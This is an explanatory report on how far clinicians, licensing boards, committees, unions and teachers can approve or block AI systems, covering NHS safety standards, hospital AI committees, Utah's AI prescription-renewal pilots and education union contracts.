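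The maker has to share its safety case report with the hospital, including any controls it expects the hospital to put in place. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) contrasts this with the international standard for medical devices, under which a maker must disclose the remaining risks but can keep its risk file to itself. The hospital cannot simply adopt the maker's report, or a neighbouring hospital's, because DCB0160 covers the risks in its own wards and routines. Even so, this assessment falls short of local validation, because an officer could carefully log every hazard without measuring how many cases of pneumonia the program misses among the hospital's own patients.

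Before the program goes live, both the clinical safety officer and senior management have to agree. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation held in 2026, describes the officer as the person who provides "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". Senior management authorises the deployment and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. An officer who is not satisfied can withhold approval, and the NHS tells adopters that they should not adopt a technology that fails the standards. The officer's power is a sign-off, which falls between being informed and deciding alone. Formally, the hospital should not go ahead without the officer's approval, but the officer cannot make it buy anything.

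The law behind the sign-off is weaker than this description suggests. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 required health bodies only to "have regard to" such standards, meaning they had to take them seriously but could depart from them for good reason. Parliament has since replaced this with a duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and in February 2026 it allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers. But NHS England says that the older duty still applies to the current versions of the two standards, and that future versions are likely to use the new powers. A hospital that deployed software over its officer's objection today would be ignoring official guidance and might have to defend its reasons, but the officer has no obvious way to stop it.

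The standards also leave out some of the AI that doctors might most want to check. According to Shahidipour, they do not apply to software built into a physical device such as an X-ray machine, or to medical software that runs outside a health IT system. A tool that warns of drug interactions inside an electronic prescribing system needs a safety case, but a stand-alone diagnostic program that could do as much harm may not. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) records that the health service widened the standard that year to include medical devices. In 2026 the health service was asking whether the standards should apply to them at all.

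A small organisation, such as a general practice with four doctors, is unlikely to have a trained safety officer, so NHS England suggests that it ask its commissioning body or local network of practices for advice. The practice is still responsible for operating the software safely.

### How far NHS bodies comply

No national body counts the software used in the NHS or the safety cases behind it. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations early that year, asking how many digital health technologies each used and how many of these had safety case reports under the two standards. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave at least a total, and together they reported 14,747 deployments. Hospital and mental health trusts, which run most NHS hospitals, had an average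 of 107 each.

Where organisations reported on assurance, about 70% of deployments had no report under either standard, 17% had reports under both, and 13% had a report under only one. In the typical trust, about a quarter of systems were fully assured. Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for every system they used, and sixteen reported none for any system.

These figures count documents, so a trust that wrote a careful safety case in 2019 and then lost track of it looks the same as one that never wrote any. The researchers did not compare harm to patients with and without assurance. They also did not separate AI from other software, so the study does not show whether hospitals take more care over an AI system than over an appointments system. Still, the officer's sign-off does little if hospitals routinely deploy software without it. Errors in ordinary software can also affect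 many patients. The researchers mention a fault in QRISK2, a calculator that family doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease, which meant clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients with wrong scores.

One reason for the low rates is that few people have the time. DBTH (2025), the trust that runs hospitals in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, described clinical safety work in its response to the request as "a small part of multiple peoples' roles". The same researchers' follow-up in *BMJ Innovations*, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found an average of one full-time-equivalent officer per organisation and 1.3 per trust. With an average of 107 systems, each full-time officer in a trust would have about 80 to assess and then reassess after updates. Written comments suggested that even these staffing figures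 were overestimates.

Eleven organisations had made the safety role part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's or an associate medical director's. This makes it easier for the officer to refuse approval, since a chief nurse is harder to overrule than a junior doctor with two hours a week for the role. But the researchers point out that senior leaders have the least time to do the work and gain less experience of it. As a result, some hospitals have safety officers without enough time to work out whether they should refuse.

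A few organisations appear not to have understood the role. Some refused the request on the grounds that disclosure might interfere with preventing crime, or under the health and safety exemption. The researchers took these replies as a sign that staff did not know what clinical safety meant.

In a May 2026 report on electronic prescribing, HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety risks in England's health service, found no national oversight or enforcement of the digital safety standards for makers or providers. It recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, check for continuing compliance with DCB0160, but only for prescribing software.

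### The 2026 review

NHS England had already started to review the standards, holding 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with safety officers, suppliers and care providers. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and every group listed AI governance among the gaps in them. Participants also thought enforcement was too weak and asked for clearer consequences for non-compliance. Their support for the standards is weaker evidence than their complaints, because people who already work with the standards are likely to believe in them.

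The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. One of its 41 questions asked whether the requirement for a clinical safety officer should remain. Another asked whether people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to do the job, perhaps with extra training or under a registered professional's supervision.

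Respondents could skip the question about whether unregistered people could hold the role, but the answer matters a great deal for clinicians' decision rights. Opening the role to safety engineers and experienced managers would ease the shortage, and an engineer may well be better than a surgeon at working out how a system can fail. But approval would no longer be reserved for clinicians. A registered nurse can lose her licence for signing off a dangerous system, which gives her a reason to resist her managers that an unregistered colleague lacks. Engineers could instead do most of the analysis and leave the signature to a clinician, but the signature might then become a formality.

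Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, defends the standards as the right instrument in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026), but argues that organisations have often reduced them to documents completed to satisfy procurement. He wants clinical safety officers to have the time, authority and protection that, in his view, they have never had. Protection is the least discussed of the three. It matters because the hospital employs the officer whose approval it needs, and the officer may have to tell the chief executive that a system she has announced to the press cannot start on schedule.

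A separate commission on AI in British healthcare, chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, reported in September 2026. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026) contains its 44 recommendations to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. The agency has accepted all of them, and its priorities for the next year include safer conditions for deployment and stronger accountability. No law changes immediately, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

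### Hospital AI committees

American hospitals have no equivalent of the clinical safety officer, and who decides has varied by hospital. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of American surgeons, describes how hospitals have traditionally left the purchase of new clinical technology to the departments that will use it, or to committees drawn from several specialties. Surgeons know what they need, but the paper argues that hospitals should govern AI centrally because nobody sees all the risks when departments buy separately. A small department is also poorly placed to ask how many mistakes a system makes and what kinds.

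In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published advice on governing AI in healthcare. Most of it recommends a central committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinical experts, specialists in ethics and law, and patient representatives. The committee would help choose the tools and stay involved through testing, introduction and monitoring. The reviewers found that much of this advice assumes a large academic hospital with specialists to spare.

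It is harder to establish who takes part in practice. Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, surveyed leaders at American medical research centres that receive a particular federal grant. They invited 64 centres and received 36 complete replies, 21 of which also covered an affiliated hospital. The questions concerned generative AI, which produces text or images. Senior leaders were involved in decisions about it at 34 of the 36 centres (94.4%). IT staff, researchers and physicians were the next most often involved. Nurses took part significantly less often than senior leaders, IT staff or researchers.

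The 94.4% is a share of institutions, so it does not mean that senior leaders joined in 94.4% of decisions. It also does not show whether anyone involved could block a decision. The institutions' own leaders answered the survey, and they might overestimate how widely they consult. Three-quarters of the centres were still experimenting with generative AI. Learning about an ordinary county hospital in late 2026 would require a different survey.

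Even so, one of its findings complicates the case for committees. Of the 36 centres, 28 had a formal committee or task force for generative AI. When asked who led the decision, respondents could choose more than one answer. They most often named a cross-functional committee (80.6%), and half named clinical leadership. Clinical leaders were more prominent at the eight centres without a formal committee. With so few centres, the difference may be due to chance, but it fits what the surgeons describe. When a hospital moves a purchase from the surgical department to a central committee, surgeons lose control of the decision and become one voice among many, though the hospital may well choose better software as a result.

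Centres without formal committees involved no patients or community representatives, so committees seem to bring in these groups while making clinicians a smaller share of those involved. Most centres (22 of 36) described their approach to adopting generative AI as centralised.

Nurses are the largest group of healthcare workers, they enter much of the data that AI systems learn from, and they are often the first to receive alerts. The National Academy of Medicine, an American body that advises on health policy, published a code of conduct for AI in 2025 that calls for oversight teams with clinicians on them. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, object that the code does not mention nurses separately, so a hospital can satisfy it by appointing only doctors. They add that it does not prescribe "role-level decision rights",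 leaving each hospital to define them. They recommend a written charter that names nursing leaders as members of the oversight committee and sets the committee's authority before it reviews its first tool. They also concede that few comparative studies have measured how much nurses' involvement improves results.

A nurse on twelve-hour shifts can make little use of a committee seat without paid time for the work. Cary and colleagues therefore ask for protected time on committees, training in how models work, and access to data on what a model is doing. The Michigan nurses who complained about sepsis alerts could tell without this support that there were too many, but they would have needed all of it to vote on whether to buy the model.

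### What the committees test

A committee can refuse a bad system only if somebody tests it. Duke University's health system, which has gone further than most, sends each model through a series of checkpoints, from development to use on patients, where reviewers can hold it back. Hussein and colleagues report that Duke had 52 models under this scheme when its designers published their account. Many of the frameworks they reviewed also recommend a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but the clinicians caring for them do not see its output. Staff can then compare its predictions with what happened, without putting patients at risk.

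Hussein and colleagues cite findings that most American hospitals use predictive models, but that only two-thirds assess them for accuracy and half for bias. The figures cover all kinds of predictive models, including the simple scores that hospitals have used for years. Still, about a third of the hospitals using predictive models could not have told their own committee, if they had one, whether a model worked on their patients.

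A committee may also be unable to get the information it needs to check for bias. According to The Regulatory Review, Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A committee that wants to know how a system performs on Black patients may have to find out for itself.

Hussein and colleagues report that in one public set of chest images that developers often use, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is the treatment for the condition. A program trained on these images could score well by learning to recognise the tube, but it would then be least useful for patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed. A radiologist who was shown the images would notice the tubes at once, and a statistician would see the accuracy fall if somebody suggested testing the program on patients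 without tubes.

A hospital committee's charter may let it make the final decision or only recommend one. The hospital usually wrote the charter, so it can usually change it. An individual clinician on the committee almost never has a veto.

### Expert panels that advise regulators

Clinicians can also influence a system before it reaches hospitals, by serving on panels that advise regulators. The FDA created a Digital Health Advisory Committee in 2023, with members from medicine and technical fields. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the agency asked it about medical devices that use generative AI, including what evidence makers should provide before sale and how to monitor the devices afterwards. The second meeting, a year later, covered generative AI for mental health. Both meetings dealt with a class of products rather than one company's application, so the committee helped shape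 the rules but had no approval to grant or refuse.

When an FDA advisory committee votes on a product, the vote does not bind the agency. The best-known example is a drug, the Alzheimer's treatment aducanumab. In November 2020 a committee of outside experts found the evidence for it insufficient. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members of the committee resigned. Their advisory role let the experts make their case publicly and at length, but not block the approval. Their objection still hurt the agency, because everyone could see that it had gone against their advice.

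The European Union gives its panels a somewhat stronger position. Notified bodies, many of them private companies, certify medical devices for the European market. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evidence for certain high-risk devices to an independent panel, most of whose members are clinicians and scientists. The panel has 21 days to decide whether the device is novel or worrying enough to need an opinion, and 60 days to give one. A notified body that goes against the panel's advice must fully justify its decision, so the panel's power counts on the scale as advice with a duty to reply.

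The duty covers little AI, however. The procedure applies to the riskiest implants and to some devices that put medicines into the body or remove them. A program that reads scans is in neither group, no matter how serious the diagnosis. The doctors on the panels may examine a new heart valve closely but never see the software that selects patients for it.

### Laws that reserve a decision for a clinician

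Some legislatures have reserved certain decisions for clinicians. The best-known American example is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. The insurer must also make sure that the tool considers the patient's own medical history and circumstances and does not rely solely on data about groups.

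The law requires a doctor to decide refusals but lets software approve a treatment without one, because the legislature was worried about wrongful refusals. The doctor works for the insurer or under contract to it. She has full authority over each refusal, but no say in whether the insurer uses the software, which cases it sends her or how many she must decide in an hour.

Those conditions can make the right meaningless. In 2023, before California passed its law, ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that matched claims against lists of approved tests and sent the mismatches to company doctors to reject. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system handled routine, low-cost tests and sped up payment. Even so, a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A law that reserves a decision for doctors achieves more if it also limits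 how fast they have to make it.

Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred AI from conducting psychotherapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative help, and a therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI helps to produce. The ban keeps whole products off the market, which no individual therapist could do. But the legislature made that choice, and it gave therapists no power to let in a good system or keep out a bad one that the law allows. Legislatures can also loosen restrictions, as Utah did when it allowed an AI to renew prescriptions. Utah's medical board later objected to the scheme.

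### Nurses' contracts

Unionized nurses can bargain for rights that the hospital's charter does not give them. Nurses at several large private hospitals in New York City went on strike in January 2026, partly over AI, and the agreements that ended the strikes at Montefiore and Mount Sinai included safeguards on its use. Such safeguards may require the hospital to give notice of a new system, discuss its effects on staffing, or let nurses depart from its output without punishment.

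Such clauses usually require managers to consult staff or to answer their advice. Their advantage over a committee seat is that the hospital cannot change them alone. If managers ignore a clause, the union can file a grievance and, under most contracts, take it to an independent arbitrator. With a contract that entitled them to a reply before BioButton arrived, the nurses at UC Davis could have insisted on clear answers about its alerts.

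The union bargains for its members' working conditions, though, so it represents patients' interests only where they match its members'. They often match, as when too many alerts exhaust nurses and endanger patients, but they may conflict over a safe system that would let a ward run with fewer nurses. Contracts also protect only the staff they cover, and most American nurses do not belong to a union.

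### What doctors ask for

Doctors' requests are less specific than the nurses' demands. Two-thirds of respondents to a recent American Medical Association survey already used AI in their work, according to The Regulatory Review, and many wanted "increased oversight" of it. The Association's surveys have also found that doctors want a channel for reporting problems, assurances about privacy, and protection from liability for a model's errors.

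More oversight could mean a stronger FDA, a better hospital committee or a personal right of refusal, and each would distribute power quite differently. Price would have the FDA and medical organisations test how well AI performs with minimal help from clinicians, which would relieve individual clinicians of much of the checking. A doctor worried about liability may also prefer this, because a patient's lawyer could question any colleague who signs a system off. She has some reason for caution from England too, where safety officers have the formal approval power that many clinicians elsewhere would like, but most have to fit the work in around another job.

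## What happened when Utah's medical board objected to an AI that renews prescriptions?

In January 2026, members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which helps decide who may practise medicine in the state, learned from the news that Utah had allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions. Both sides put their arguments in writing, so the case shows in unusual detail how much a profession's official body can do once a government has decided to go ahead.

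### The power to waive rules

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP). Under the act, a company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can ask for "regulatory mitigation", in which the state relaxes the rule for that company for up to 12 months at a time. The company has to show that it can run and pay for a test of the product, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that the test is small enough for the risk. The office can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

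The AI office cannot waive a medical rule without the signature of the director of the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which enforces licensing law. The required sign-off therefore comes from a state official, whose division is in the same Department of Commerce as the AI office. The Act requires the office to consult "relevant agencies" about the terms of an agreement and allows it to consult outside experts about the applicant, but it does not mention licensing boards.

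### The agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York startup, runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. It asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The company and two state bodies signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026.

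A Utah patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets can open an account, prove her identity and photograph the pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the tablets for 30, 60 or 90 days and tells the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI. If they don't, a doctor takes over. She pays $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

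The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But the agreement's list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

The plan would reduce doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic proposed to measure how often the doctors agreed with the AI, but the plan did not set a minimum level of agreement.

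The division also promised not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice for these renewals. It would not discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely because the system had issued renewals in that doctor's name, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, suggested that the pilot would give the state medical board a chance to learn from experience, and promised to share the results with it. Being informed is the lowest step on the scale of decision rights. Yet nobody told the board about the agreement in the more than ten weeks between its signing and the announcement.

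### The letter and the reply

Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, attended the board's meeting in March. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), members told him that the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence, and some objected to particular drugs on the list. They asked whether doctors could opt out. Boyd said they could not, because patients choose whether to use the service.

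On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) signed a letter to the office. They supported the legislature's wish to explore AI but argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to judge whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Otherwise, they warned, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it started, and they recommended suspending the pilot at once, "pending further discussion".

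Boyd and the division's director, Mark Steinagel, answered for the state the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, a number of which the office had adopted. Because a doctor was still approving every renewal, they saw no need to suspend the pilot. They reminded the board that it "serves in an advisory capacity", and invited it to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and help find specialists to review them.

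In a footnote, Boyd and Steinagel objected to the letter itself, writing that Utah's open-meetings law allowed the board to issue such recommendations only out of a public meeting. The law has a good purpose, to stop public bodies from settling their business in private, but it also slows a board that wants to object to something already under way. The office, which has a director instead of a committee, had kept the agreement private until January.

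The department later told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board. That reading of the Act is defensible, since the division had taken part and the Act leaves consulting outside experts to the office's discretion. But it doesn't explain why the office chose to consult other doctors and not those on the board, whose job was to protect the public. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, summarized the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" in The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*.

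### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

The board's safety argument depends on what a doctor notices during a routine renewal. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, described a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, which leads the clinician to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's system also asks about symptoms, but the patient has to recognise and report them, and nobody examines her.

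Defenders of the pilot can reply that many renewals already happen without an examination. Doctronic noted in its proposal that clinicians often renew a prescription without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the board was comparing the AI with good practice, while the state was comparing it with ordinary practice. The state's AI office made its comparison explicit in May, when it considered whether Doctronic should have to see the health records kept by a patient's own doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of those records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair for a simple drug and a stable patient, but weaker for a blood thinner, where the usual practice may itself be too lax.

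Poor access to doctors is a strong argument for AI renewals in Utah. According to the proposal, all but five of the state's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors. Patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed, and says that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Pavelle has a financial interest in this argument, and many of those patients face obstacles that a $4 renewal wouldn't remove, such as the price of the drug. Still, doctors who worry that patients will stay on outdated drugs should also consider the harm to patients who run out of drugs they need.

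The two sides also disagreed about who would answer for a mistake. The software could renew a prescription that a family doctor had meant to reconsider, and she had no way to keep her patients out of the scheme. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, and the company took out malpractice insurance. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The state later updated the pilot's terms to clarify liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor and that companies may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm. It also describes the licensing standards for those doctors as "untouched",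 which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise not to discipline them for renewals issued in their names.

Mello also worried that a vendor could change the system substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the idea of AI prescribing but wants something like a licence for it. He and others told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

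The state's best argument is that it was running a test. Utah's rules are written for human prescribers, and the state can't learn whether to change them without trying a system under supervision. The office receives monthly reports and can stop the pilot at any time. Aaron disputed this argument too, telling KUER that Doctronic's data collection was flawed, so Utah might end up with harmed patients and poor evidence. He also considered the system a medical device, which federal law would normally cover, but the FDA had declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview. That left the state as the only regulator that had examined the system before patients used it.

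In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and medical students, also expressed concern about the pilot. The College and its Utah chapter wrote to the board, which could only advise, urging it to press for strong safeguards and for doctors to keep overseeing prescribing.

### What the pilot has found so far

In May the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the remaining cases the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with the AI's decision to pass a case on 69% of the time and found it too cautious the rest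 of the time.

A commentator on the website Human Progress thought the review looked "very reasonable". Nothing in it suggests a reckless system, and *Healthcare AI*, Utah's presentation to the board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, though. Of 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved about six of the other nine. The figures include no second review of the 91, so the second doctor could only raise the total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The sample was also small. The state has since started an independent review.

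A more basic limit is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the doctor would both approve her blood thinner, and the pilot would count this as agreement. To find such cases, the state would have to follow patients for months and compare them with similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs.

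The same weakness matters if a patient lies. About three months into the pilot, the state disclosed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that an outside red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office said that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. No one had reported a serious safety incident by then. The hard stops address the most obvious fear, that people with addictions would talk the system into supplying opioids. They do less to protect someone who gives false answers to get an ordinary drug that is dangerous for them, and the office's assurance about typical users doesn't cover that person.

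The pilot was still in phase one in August, although the company had told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By October the office had made that move harder by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs instead of 250 in total. The office must still approve the change. The original list has nine classes of drugs. If the office uses those as its groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave phase one. The state also removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache pill that contains the sedative butalbital.

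Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026. Renewal isn't automatic, and the office said it would have to decide whether Doctronic could continue.

### The acne agreement

On 5 October the state announced three more healthcare pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI may start a treatment.

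A patient with acne scans her face with Nolla's app and fills in her medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses a cream or gel and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. The medicines are much less risky than many of Doctronic's. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists eight, all applied to the skin, and says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Only adults with mild to moderate acne who are not pregnant and do not have a weakened immune system can take part, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours.

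Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews after they go out. Later they check at least 10% a month. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still objected. He thinks an AI that practises medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as a person, and doubts that it can.

This time the state consulted the board. Nolla was the first company to meet the board's members before approval, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the prescription reviews. The board had also set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. The state had asked the board for help with about 40 of them.

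The board therefore went from hearing about a pilot on the news to being consulted and choosing a doctor for the review process, but it did not gain a vote or a veto. The office and the division still sign the agreements. The doctor oversees checks on individual prescriptions and can report that the AI is choosing the wrong creams, but the office decides whether to let it continue.

### Hand-picked experts and a standing board

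In April the state's main defence was that doctors had already reviewed the pilot. It was reasonable to want such a review, and for some proposals hand-picked specialists are better judges than a licensing board. A dermatologist knows more than most board members about grading acne, and a pharmacist knows more about drug interactions. Choosing reviewers to suit each product also lets the office bring in people who understand software and avoid relying on board members who might be protecting their own profession's work.

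But the office chose the reviewers, set their questions and decided which of their suggestions to adopt. The reply to the board did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions, and the department didn't immediately answer when KUER asked for them, so outsiders could not tell whether these doctors had recommended the pilot or only listed its faults. The state's later advisory group is more open, since the presentation to the board names 12 of its members. They include doctors, a pharmacist, a state legislator, a partner in an investment firm and Mello, who had criticised the Doctronic contract in print. Experts chosen by the office can evidently be independent, but that depends on the office continuing to invite people who disagree with it.

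The board could object without an invitation because it existed before Doctronic applied, it holds public meetings and publishes its minutes, and its members could speak in their own names against a decision that the state regarded as closed. Within six months the state had tightened the test for phase two, dropped two drugs, begun an independent review and brought the board into its vetting. The board's letter was probably one reason, but the press, the American College of Physicians and academic critics were also pressing for changes, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports only that the office was bringing in more expertise after the criticism. The state did not grant the board's one formal request, an immediate suspension. The office's published procedure now gives the board a role in vetting, but the Act does not require the office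 to submit the next proposal to the board.

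## What say do teachers have over AI in schools and universities?

Utah's doctors could object to the prescription pilot through a licensing board the state already had. American teachers usually object through a union or, at a university, a faculty senate elected by professors. Neither normally has the power to approve software. Teachers get most of their influence by bargaining with their employers and sitting on policy committees. One of the country's two big teachers' unions has also been bargaining with AI companies and announced its first agreement, with Microsoft, in September 2026.

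### Who buys classroom software

In most American school districts, voters elect a school board that sets policy and approves large contracts, and a superintendent and staff choose the products. Teachers may sit on the committee that compares the options, but the board can buy a product without their agreement. In New York City, the mayor controls the schools. In some countries, the national government decides. South Korea's education ministry introduced AI textbooks in 2025, but the National Assembly took away their status as official textbooks that August, after opposition from teachers' unions and parents. At universities, the president and administration sign the contracts under the authority of a governing board.

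Teachers can bypass all of these people by opening an account themselves. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, offers verified American schoolteachers a free plan, Claude for Teachers, for work such as planning lessons, writing quizzes and corresponding with parents. A teacher who signs up alone decides for herself whether to use the tool in her own work, but that authority doesn't extend to her pupils' records. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload pupils' work without further approval from their district might break FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records.

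### What union contracts provide

Most states require districts to bargain with a teachers' union over pay, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Districts generally keep control of educational policy, so a union that wants a say over AI has to show that AI is a working condition. A few states prohibit this bargaining, and North Carolina does not recognise public employees' collective agreements.

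In material included in the Massachusetts Teachers Association's campaign toolkit, the Somerville Educators' Union, near Boston, asserts that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining and that the school committee (the Massachusetts name for a school board) cannot settle it alone. This is the union's own reading of state law. Even if it is correct, the union would not have a veto, because an employer that has bargained in good faith to a deadlock can often go ahead with its plans.

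Somerville's union wants an immediate pause on generative AI, and on AI that acts by itself, until the two sides agree on contract language. It also wants a strict policy under which "all stakeholders" help select technologies that have already passed rigorous tests. The toolkit includes a sample letter for asking a district about its plans. The letter's requests include a list of every AI program the district uses or has chosen but not yet started. An honest answer would let a union object to a program before the district deploys it, an opportunity Utah's medical board did not have.

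The toolkit also contains sample resolutions that school committees could pass to adopt a moratorium on AI products that pupils use, a policy for approving AI, or both. The association is asking elected officials to limit themselves. A later committee could repeal the resolution, whereas a contract clause would bind the district until the contract expires.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has nearly 1.9 million members, including schoolteachers, professors and nurses. Its *AFT AI Toolkit* (2026) quotes contract clauses that AFT affiliates and other unions have won. All the contracts the toolkit quotes cover colleges and universities.

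| Contract | What the clause provides | What kind of say it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern Illinois University, 2026 | The university may not lay off union staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI. | None over tools; it protects jobs |
| City University of New York, 2023–27 | Whoever teaches a course must hold an instructional staff title. | None over tools; it protects jobs |
| Brown University postdoctoral researchers, 2025–29 | The university notifies the union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discusses them. | Being informed and consulted |
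| Oregon State University, 2024–29 | A joint committee, half from each side, meets once a year or as the parties agree. | Consultation |
| Librarians at Miami University, Ohio, 2025 | A joint committee discusses concerns, and the university "may also consider" its guidelines on particular tools. | Consultation |
| Heartland Community College, Illinois, 2025 | A committee reviews proposed tools and makes formal recommendations, and the college must show it vendor contracts on request. | Advice, with a right to information |
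| Librarians, archivists and museum staff at the University of Michigan, 2025–29 | Staff use their own judgment about when AI suits their work, and the university needs written consent to imitate anyone's voice or likeness. | Individual choice, and a veto over one use |

None of these clauses lets teachers stop their institution from buying a tool. Heartland's comes closest. Its committee can see what the vendor has promised, what data it collects and how the tool might change teachers' work, which is information many hospital committees would like to have. But the college can buy the tool even if the committee recommends against it. The Michigan clause protects a librarian who prefers to answer a question without AI, but it would not stop the university from putting a chatbot on the library's website.

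A union is likely to advertise its best contracts, so ordinary ones are probably weaker. The AFT's model contract language, updated in May 2026, goes further than most of the seven clauses. It covers job security, workload, intellectual property and shared governance of AI policy, and includes a right to audit generative AI systems. An audit would let a union check a tool without relying on the vendor's figures.

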